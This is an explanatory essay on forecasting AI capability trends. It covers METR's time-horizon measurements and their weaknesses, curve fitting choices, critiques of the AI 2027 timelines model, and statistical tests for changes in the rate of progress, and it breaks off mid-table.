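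A forecaster who wants one long series has to join the two versions. METR used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it hadn't measured again, and the new ones for everything later. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, at 196 days. This is only partly reassuring, because the three oldest models strongly affect the fitted line and their values are the same in both versions. The join also creates a kink, because the new version lowered GPT-4's horizon but left GPT-3.5's unchanged.

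A better method is to use the models measured on both versions to convert old values into new ones:

log(new horizon) = a + b · log(old horizon)

If b is 1, the old values can be converted to the new version by multiplying them by a constant, and the doubling time stays the same. If b is greater than 1, each doubling on the old tasks corresponds to more than one doubling on the new ones. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted this line to seven models and got a b of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, so the change of tasks can account for most of the fall from 165 to 131 days.

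The conversion matters most for the oldest models. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds on the original tasks, roughly an eleventh of GPT-4's. With a b of 1.206, the gap grows to about 18-fold, which puts GPT-3.5 at about 12 seconds on the revised tasks. METR's join leaves it at 30 seconds, a seventh of GPT-4's new value. The 12-second figure is a rough guess, because GPT-4 is the weakest model with published figures on both versions and the conversion might not hold for weaker models. Costa calculates that a link with seven models can reliably detect that b differs from 1 only if the difference is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models with a similar spread of ability.

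### Running out of hard tasks

A test reaches *saturation* when it is so easy that its scores no longer distinguish strong systems. On most benchmarks, the scores then cluster near the maximum. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so there is little room for higher scores. A time horizon has no maximum, so when METR's tasks saturate, the confidence interval widens instead, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

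That interval, from 5 to 66 hours, spans a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the error bar for this one model covers about 16 months of progress. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, which Becker remembered as 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, and its published estimate was 12 hours by the time Lee wrote. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

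Marcus objects that Mythos "breaks" the chart only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remains at 80%. He is right about the room at 80%, since Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos at four hours. But METR gets both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. If a model starts solving more of the very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved. Switching to 80% therefore postpones the problem of having too few long tasks but doesn't solve it.

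More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. A reply in the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* mentions several researcher-years of work on a set of tasks that is still incomplete. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

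When METR can't measure a model's time horizon, some forecasters estimate it from a capability index. According to Naam, Todd used Anthropic's index to put the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that the relation between the index and the horizon, which comes from models METR could still measure, also holds for models it can't. Adding such points to the series and fitting a line through them mostly reproduces that assumption.

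METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, introduced a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than before, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but results on tasks that require judgment were much weaker. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

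The longer tasks extend the range of the chart, but they make the series depend even more on estimated human times. They also require another join between versions, and this time the latest models measured on the old version have the widest uncertainty intervals.

### The human times

Nathan Witkin's main objection to METR's chart is to how METR measured the time people take on tasks. METR recruited 140 engineers, mostly through its employees' professional networks. The tasks Witkin examined have about three successful attempts each. METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most people made more money by working slowly. Models may also have memorised some solutions, because about a third of the tasks in the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks have public solutions.

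Witkin disputes the defence that errors in the human times don't affect the slope, because the errors probably aren't the same size for short and long tasks. A specialist can't finish a very short task much faster than a newcomer, but might finish a long one in a fraction of the time. The long tasks would then be shorter than METR thinks, recent models would be less far ahead of old ones, and the true doubling time would be longer.

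METR did not comment before Witkin's article came out, but a January 2026 note by one of the original paper's main authors addresses many of the same points. METR (2026) accepts that the horizons of individual models are imprecise and that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired. It defends the slope by arguing that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

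This defence works better for the long series than for recent years. Suppose the shortest times are right and the longest are five times too long. The long series covers a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. The error removes 2.3 of them, which lengthens the doubling time from 196 days to about 240. But from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on the revised tasks grew only 91-fold, or 6.5 doublings. The same error over that range would lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to about 200, and most of the apparent acceleration would disappear. METR acknowledges in its note that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. It credits this point to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

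Witkin also complains that METR's confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is good evidence that noise in the timings doesn't produce the trend. It doesn't answer Witkin's argument about specialists, because most of the people in METR's data weren't specialists in the tasks they were given.

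Other errors could instead make the measured horizons too short. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, though a person giving up after ten hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR, and considers it the one bias that could still change the doubling time.

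In replies to readers at Transformer, Witkin went further and said that people should not update on the chart at all. That is too strong, because the horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 13 doublings. Even if the human times for the long tasks were 18 times too high, which is the largest gap METR found between newcomers and the people who maintained its code, nine doublings would remain. Witkin has better reason to dismiss the similar trends that METR found in other fields. Many of the human times behind those trends were also guesses, and AI companies train their models on the same kinds of task.

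### How much of the evidence is independent

Costa's audit, which covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones. Costa collected data on 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight (anyone can download and run the model), along with 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections. The forecast needed assumptions that the data couldn't support, so Costa wrote about the data instead. The sample is selective, so its percentages don't describe the whole field.

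One of the three bottlenecks Costa found is that the measurements rarely cover the same systems. A forecaster who wants to relate capability to training computation needs both figures for each model, and only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training computation and a METR horizon. The gaps aren't random. Estimates of computation were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample, while none of the open-weight systems had a METR horizon. The open-weight systems lacked horizons partly because Costa used only Time Horizon 1.1. METR had measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but on the original tasks.

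The links between versions of a benchmark are another limitation, and METR's link is one of the better ones. Costa also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems with scores on both. The slope of the link was 0.98, 1.04, 1.31 or 1.98, depending on how Costa transformed the scores before fitting the line. Six systems are too few to show which slope is right.

The last bottleneck is that most of the evidence comes from one source. Of 71 substantive measurements in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa points out that these measurements share tasks, scoring and fitting methods, so an error in one is likely to be in the others. The count overstates the concentration somewhat, because the 52 measurements are the 50% and 80% horizons of 26 systems. Counting each system once lowers METR's share to 58%, which is still a lot given that the field uses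 these measurements to forecast when AI systems will do a month of autonomous work.

Costa suggests, as one remedy, that evaluators rerun a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a test changes. Companies withdraw their closed models, which is one reason METR could remeasure only 14 of its 33 models, but anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can still test it years later.

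## Choosing the scale and the curve

Two curves can fit the same past measurements equally well and still give dates years apart for when the indicator will reach a target. Each curve implies a different process behind the data, so the choice between them depends partly on what the forecaster believes about that process.

In this table, y is the indicator, t is time, and the other letters are numbers that the forecaster fits or assumes.

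| Curve | Formula | Growth per unit of time | Successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | constant | each takes twice as long as the last |
| Exponential | y = a · e^(kt) | proportional to y | all take the same time, ln 2 / k |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | proportional to y · (1 − y/L) | slow down, then stop below the ceiling L |
| Hyperbolic | y = C / (s − t) | proportional to y² | each takes half as long as the last |
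| Shrinking doublings | y = a · (1 − (1 − r)t/T)^(ln 2 / ln r) | proportional to a power of y above 1 | each takes r times as long as the last |

A linear trend suits a process that adds the same amount every year, like a factory running at constant capacity. Growth is exponential when gains build on earlier gains, as with compound interest, or when the inputs themselves grow exponentially. A logistic curve begins like an exponential but slows as it approaches its ceiling L, reaching half of L at its midpoint, time m. New products often spread like this, because eventually few people are left to buy one. In hyperbolic growth, a higher level also raises the percentage growth rate, so the curve becomes infinite at a finite date, s.

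Shrinking doublings are a milder version of the same thing. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1) = T(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

When r is less than 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings fit into a total time of T / (1 − r). Setting r to one half gives the hyperbola, and values close to 1 give a nearly exponential curve. Growth with r below 1 is *superexponential*, meaning faster than any constant doubling time allows. It could happen, for example, if AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

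### A month of work on two curves

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes on METR's revised tasks. The target of 167 hours is 31.3 times as long, or 4.97 doublings. At a constant 131 days per doubling, the time horizon would reach the target 651 days after that release, in early September 2027. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it would reach the target after 131 × (1 − 0.9^4.97) / 0.1, or 534 days, in mid-May 2027.

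The four-month difference grows quickly for more distant targets. The horizon reaches ten years of full-time work in February 2030 if the doubling time is constant, and in June 2028 if it shrinks. With the shrinking doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite after 131 / 0.1 = 1,310 days, in late June 2029. On that day, the exponential gives a horizon of about 5,500 hours, or a little under three years of work.

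New measurements take a long time to distinguish the two curves. A year after the starting date, the exponential gives 37 hours and the curve with shrinking doubling times gives 46. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks, so it couldn't have told the two curves apart.

### A hyperbola that ran out

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population estimates in 1960. Their formula was

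N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. It becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, which the authors put in the title of their paper, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The reasoning behind the curve was sensible. People cooperate and invent things that help more people survive, so a larger population can grow at a faster percentage rate.

The process changed within about a decade, when families in much of the world began having fewer children. The percentage growth rate peaked in the late 1960s, but the population stayed near the curve for much longer. The formula gives 3.6 billion for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion people, and 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. By the start of 2020 it is far too high, giving about 27 billion when the true figure was 7.8 billion. The growth rate showed the change much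 earlier than the total did. Someone who checked only the total could have believed in the hyperbola for 30 years after its mechanism had stopped working.

### Logarithms and log-odds

A logarithmic scale suits an indicator that is always positive, has no upper limit, and has errors that grow with its size, such as time horizon, computing power or revenue. The choice of scale affects the fit because the usual method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the data. If the data are in minutes, a 50% error on a model with a 173-minute horizon counts about a thousand times as much as a 50% error on a model with a 5.4-minute horizon, whereas the two errors count equally if the data are in logarithms.

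A success rate can't go above 100%, so it needs a different scale, usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate as a fraction. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line on this scale. Suppose a score rises from 20% to 50% in six months. Straight lines through the raw scores and through the log-odds both predict 80% after another six months. Six months after that, the raw-score line predicts 110%, which is impossible, while the log-odds line predicts 94%.

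Log-odds also show how much work can remain near the top. Going from 99% to 99.9% is as large a step as going from 50% to 91%, which matters for safety targets because they often require very low failure rates. But scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the forecaster has to fit the underlying counts of successes and failures instead. The scale also assumes a ceiling of 100%, and the real ceiling is lower if a benchmark's answer key contains errors.

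### Capability has no natural unit

Taking logarithms can turn a steep curve into a straight line, so it isn't obvious what shape AI progress really has. Epoch AI's capability index rises roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizon curves steeply upwards. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that these are essentially the same picture with a stretched axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. Telling whether progress is steady or accelerating requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, just as each degree Celsius is an equal step in temperature, and nobody has such a scale for AI. A person who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but not 50% better.

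The time horizon has the same problem, even though minutes are real units. The essay gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. (Using the lower figure for Opus 4.5 would add about 17 days to the constant-doubling date above.) If minutes measured capability, the gain between these two models, released less than three months apart, would exceed all earlier progress in AI. The essay suggests, more plausibly, that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in an AI system's ability would appear as exponential gains in minutes. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6 percentage points more of the tasks.

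The ECI's units also depend on an assumption, that the same S-shaped formula, stretched or shifted as needed, connects capability and score on every benchmark. Other formulas can fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Benchmarks released since 2024 also separate stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, according to the essay, so steady progress could look like a speed-up. METR's chart has a similar change, from very short tasks to longer ones. The essay therefore suggests that the acceleration visible in both indicators in 2024 may be partly a shared distortion, though it calls the evidence far from conclusive.

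This is a strong objection to statements like "AI became twice as capable this year". It matters less for a projection with a fixed target, because reaching 167 hours is the same event whether the chart shows minutes or logarithms. But any steadily rising curve is straight on some scale, so forecasters can't justify extending a straight line just because it seems the most cautious choice, as people often do. It is better to test several curves on the same data, as Epoch AI has done with eight, and to explain why the process should follow the one chosen.

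### Why early data can't show a ceiling

Every exponential trend in the physical world stops eventually, so a logistic curve seems the natural way to allow for a limit. The trouble is that the early part of the data contains almost no information about where the limit is. The logistic formula is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Well before the midpoint m, the term e^(−k(t − m)) is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 changes little. This leaves

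y ≈ L · e^(k(t − m)) = (L · e^(−km)) · e^(kt)

Well before its midpoint m, a logistic curve with ceiling L is close to an exponential with growth rate k and starting level L · e^(−km). Early data can therefore determine k and the starting level, but not L and m separately. If a forecaster doubles the ceiling and delays the midpoint by one doubling time, the early curve barely changes. A ceiling a thousand times higher fits the same data if the midpoint is about ten doubling times later.

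A logistic curve falls below its early exponential by a fraction y/L, the share of the ceiling already reached. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of exactly 167 hours, METR's target, would approach the target forever without reaching it. Yet at 320 minutes, it is only 3% below the exponential that reaches the target in September 2027. Even at the midpoint, it is lower by only a factor of two, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended by a factor of roughly three or four in each direction. Detecting a ceiling therefore takes several models after the midpoint, or much better measurements.

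The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario used a logistic curve to estimate when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters chose 1.5 as their estimate of the best human performance and assumed a ceiling of 2.0. They reported that changing the ceiling to anything between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, pointed out that all of these ceilings were above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, the score would never reach 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve showed AI already close to its maximum score, which titotal didn't believe either.

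### The S-curve paper of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and argued that a plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth. A single logistic curve had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, so by that fit the horizon's fastest growth, measured in minutes, was already over.

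They also built a model that multiplies base capability, which comes from the size of AI models and their training data, by a factor for reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly starting with OpenAI's o1. Each part follows its own S-curve, with a fitted midpoint of 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

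On the models in the sample, the single S-curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison gives the S-curve a large advantage, because Ge and colleagues both fitted and judged it by errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Measuring errors in minutes also means that the few models with horizons above an hour dominate the score and GPT-2 hardly affects it.

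Another result in the paper shows how much the fitting method matters. When Ge and colleagues made both parts of their model grow exponentially, the typical error was about 54 minutes, three times that of METR's simpler exponential. Their version reduces to the simple exponential when the reasoning part is set to zero, so it could do worse only because they fitted it to successes on individual tasks rather than to the horizons. They acknowledge that these comparisons aren't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

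METR gives two reasons for using an exponential. It fitted models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. METR also saw no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data give "wildly different asymptotes" for a logistic curve, the same problem as in the derivation above. This instability is a good reason not to publish an estimated ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. The hyperbola's poor fit also doesn't rule out milder superexponential curves, since a hyperbola requires each doubling to take half as long as the last.

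Later models quickly exceeded the ceiling of the single S-curve. The best horizon METR had measured for a model released by June 2025 was o3's 94 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the implied ceiling is around 200 minutes. METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. One noisy measurement is weak evidence, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's view that the top of its interval was probably noise. But METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of that interval, five hours, was well above 200 minutes. METR's change of tasks is too small to explain the difference.

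The two-part model has to be tested on later data, because it predicts a plateau only after mid-2026. Until then its predictions should have stayed close to METR's old trend, and the real models exceeded both. A METR researcher wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours. The plateau had not arrived by November, four months after the model predicted it, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially on METR's longer tasks.

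The paper's theory is less affected by this than its forecasts are. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, slows as the components level off one after another, and flattens after the last. A long exponential trend can therefore consist of many separate advances, each with its own limit, and it continues for as long as new advances arrive. A forecaster can't tell from the curve which advance will be the last.

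### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published its timelines model in April 2025 to show why the events of *AI 2027* were plausible. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80% horizon to the level the forecasters thought such a coder would need. Eli Lifland set that level at ten years of human work, while a second forecaster chose a month and a half.

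The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. It assigned 45% probability to an exponential, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth. It also added a speed-up to each curve from AI helping with research, so even the version labelled exponential was superexponential.

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, worked out the formula for the shrinking doublings, which the forecasters had described only in words. With these settings, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, before the end of 2029. That calculation uses neither the starting horizon nor the target, so a forecaster could start from a nanosecond and require a trillion years of work, and the curve would still reach the target by then. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from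 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

The forecasters had also fixed the 10% at a single value, although it was among the most important numbers in the model. To show how little the data constrained it, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's horizons, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves were almost identical over the past data. The one with shrinking doubling times reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the one with a squared-time term in the exponent gave a horizon of a few months.

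Titotal also had some simpler complaints. The forecasters had argued for superexponential growth partly on the grounds that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. Titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it really is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. A widely shared graph of *AI 2027*'s prediction also turned out not to come from the model. Its caption gave each doubling as 15% easier rather than 10%, and Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the simulations.

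### The reply

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, conceded several errors. Titotal had helped uncover a bug in the research speed-up, and fixing it moved the median date by nine months. After this and other corrections, including some from a second critic, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

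The group defended its choice of curve and said it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Its main argument is that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate would not fall below 80% at any length. If such a system will exist one day, the horizon has to go from minutes to infinity in a finite time, which exponential growth cannot do. Lifland added that longer tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so once a system has those skills, going from a one-year horizon to two years should be easier than going from one minute to two.

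titotal had already called infinite horizons unreasonable because, taken literally, they imply a task that a person could finish only with an infinite amount of time. But the group's argument has a weakness even if infinite horizons make sense. It shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point, not that it does so before the target. The reply accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland's own guess, from experience with coding projects, was that the bend becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. For a target of a month, much of the bend might come too late to matter. For a target of ten years, it could decide the date.

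The reply is stronger on the nanosecond example. If doublings get easier as horizons get longer, a system with a much shorter horizon should have a much longer doubling time. On the original curve, 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so the doubling time there would be about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take around 160 years. Lowering the starting horizon without changing the doubling time combines two incompatible assumptions. But this doesn't answer titotal's point that after the forecaster chooses T and r, even an enormous increase in the target adds little time.

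The size of r remains mostly a matter of judgment. Lifland estimated how hard different doublings would be, without checking what the answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks suggested that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. No single r fits both estimates, but the group found no equally simple curve that fit better and settled on a median of 0.92 for its next model. In the calendar version of the formula, the curve becomes infinite after 10T when r is 0.9, after 12.5T when it is 0.92, and after 20T when it is 0.95. With a first doubling of 131 days, raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 moves that date from mid-2029 to early 2033.

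### Four revisions in eleven months

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on 31 December, replaced the *AI 2027* model. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor, mainly because the group now expected AI to help less with research before that point. It kept the superexponential curve but let users switch to an exponential. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the new model for having 33 parameters and for depending too heavily on one of them, the factor by which successive doublings get easier. Changing that factor alone could move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049.

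In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded from METR's revised tasks and from new models that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. On a curve of this kind with r at 0.92, reducing the doubling time T from 5.5 months to 4 brings the point where the horizon becomes infinite from 69 months away to 50.

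By August, the AI Futures Project was giving less weight to the time horizon. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and forecasts differed enormously because people disagreed about superexponential growth. The group now gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The forecasters extrapolated the uplift minus 1, so that zero would mean no help from AI. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes about 21 months and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

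This target is easier to defend than a horizon of one or three years. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, moves the predicted date back by less than four months. The starting values are less reliable, because they rest partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up. The group was somewhat reassured that uplift, horizons and revenue gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people guessed the parameters for all three.

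In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts much earlier. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, to arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Previously, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's investigation of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

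## Testing for a change in the rate of progress

A forecaster who concludes, as the AI Futures Project did, that progress has sped up usually drops the older data and fits the curve to the rest. This is right if the rate has changed, because keeping the old slope would give a date that is much too late. If the rate hasn't changed, the forecaster has thrown away most of a short series and is extrapolating noise. Looking at the chart isn't enough to tell which is true, because people easily see bends in random scatter.

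### Fitting a line with a bend

*Piecewise linear fitting* replaces a single straight line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the indicator, t is time and τ is the breakpoint. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ the slope is b + c, so c is the change in slope.

Epoch AI fitted this formula to the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and November 2025. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, leaving out dates near either end, where one side of the bend would contain hardly any models. For each breakpoint it found the a, b and c that gave the smallest sum of squared errors, and then it kept the breakpoint with the smallest sum of all. That was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. (For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 has a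 score of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.)

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it becomes straight when c is zero. The improvement therefore has to be big enough to justify the extra parameters. Two common yardsticks are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + k · ln n

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of data points and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with every parameter. With 17 points, ln n is 2.8, so BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does.

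The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four, counting the breakpoint. In Epoch AI's fit, adding the bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. These figures imply that the bend reduced the squared error by about 40%, which lowered the fit term in both criteria by about 9. The two extra parameters added a penalty of 4 to the AIC and 5.7 to the BIC. Epoch AI put the odds in favor of the bent line at 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC.

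This is decent evidence, but weaker than the odds suggest. The calculation counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although Epoch AI could pick the best of 5,000 dates. Some statisticians count a breakpoint chosen this way as three parameters, which would reduce the AIC advantage from 5.2 to 1.2 and make BIC favour the straight line by about 2.

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples of 17 points from the original 17, with some models repeated and others left out. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of these samples and the better BIC in about 80%. Both figures are probably too high, because each sample contains only about 11 different models on average, and it is easier to fit a bend to 11 points than to 17. The resampling was more useful for showing how uncertain the timing and size of the change are. The 90% range was March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint and 1.3 to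 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes.

The earlier slope is less certain than the later one. Only six of the 17 models came out before the breakpoint, and four of those came out within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022, when the record rose from 104 to 119. The first of the four, DeepMind's Gopher, has an interval of 82 to 110. Epoch AI found that leaving out the models from before 2023 did not substantially change its conclusions.

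### Known and unknown dates

If the date of the possible change comes from outside the data, there is a simpler test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to the whole series and calls its squared error S. Then the forecaster fits separate lines to the data before and after the date, with squared errors S₁ and S₂, and calculates

F = ((S − S₁ − S₂) / k) ÷ ((S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k))

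Here k is the number of parameters in each line, which is two. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator is the remaining error per spare data point. If nothing has changed and the series is long, F exceeds 3.0 5% of the time.

That threshold is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the series. Trying every date and reporting the largest F raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). The risk rises less for tests at neighbouring dates, because they share most of their data. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large the biggest F tends to be when there has been no change. For a search over the middle 70% of a series, the 5% threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks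 in 1998. Their procedure finds the best single break, tests whether a second one improves the fit by more than chance would, and keeps adding breaks until the next one doesn't.

Neither set of published thresholds suits AI data very well. Both were calculated for long series, and Andrews's also for series with no underlying trend. A more practical method is to generate thousands of artificial series that follow a straight line, with the real release dates and a realistic amount of noise, then search each one for its best break. If a tenth of them contain a break as strong as the one in the real data, the real break is only weak evidence that the rate of progress changed.

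It is also hard to find a date that comes from outside the data. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first *reasoning model* (a model that works through a problem at length before answering), on 12 September 2024. This seems a natural date for a Chow test partly because scores rose so fast afterwards, so the choice is not independent of the data. It would be cleaner to name a date now, such as the release of a new kind of model, and run the test a year later.

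### Bends and jumps

An indicator can jump to a higher level and then go on rising at its old rate. This is a *level shift*, and a forecaster can allow for it by adding a second term to the formula:

y = a + b·t + d·J + c·max(0, t − τ)

J is 0 before the breakpoint and 1 after it, so d is the size of the jump. Without this term the two lines have to meet, and the fit can only represent a jump as a period of steep growth.

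The difference between a one-time jump and a faster rate of progress matters more the further away the target is. Suppose an indicator rises by 14 points a year and is 28 points below the target, so it would reach the target in two years. A jump of 7 points brings that date forward by six months, and would do the same for a target four years away. Doubling the rate brings the two-year target forward by one year and the four-year target by two.

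The first measurement after the change lies above the old line in both cases, so the forecaster needs at least one more, and usually several, to see whether the gap is growing.

### Eight curves on four indicators

Epoch AI's first analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one. The bent line would also have fit the data better if progress had been speeding up smoothly all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

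| Curve | Formula | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
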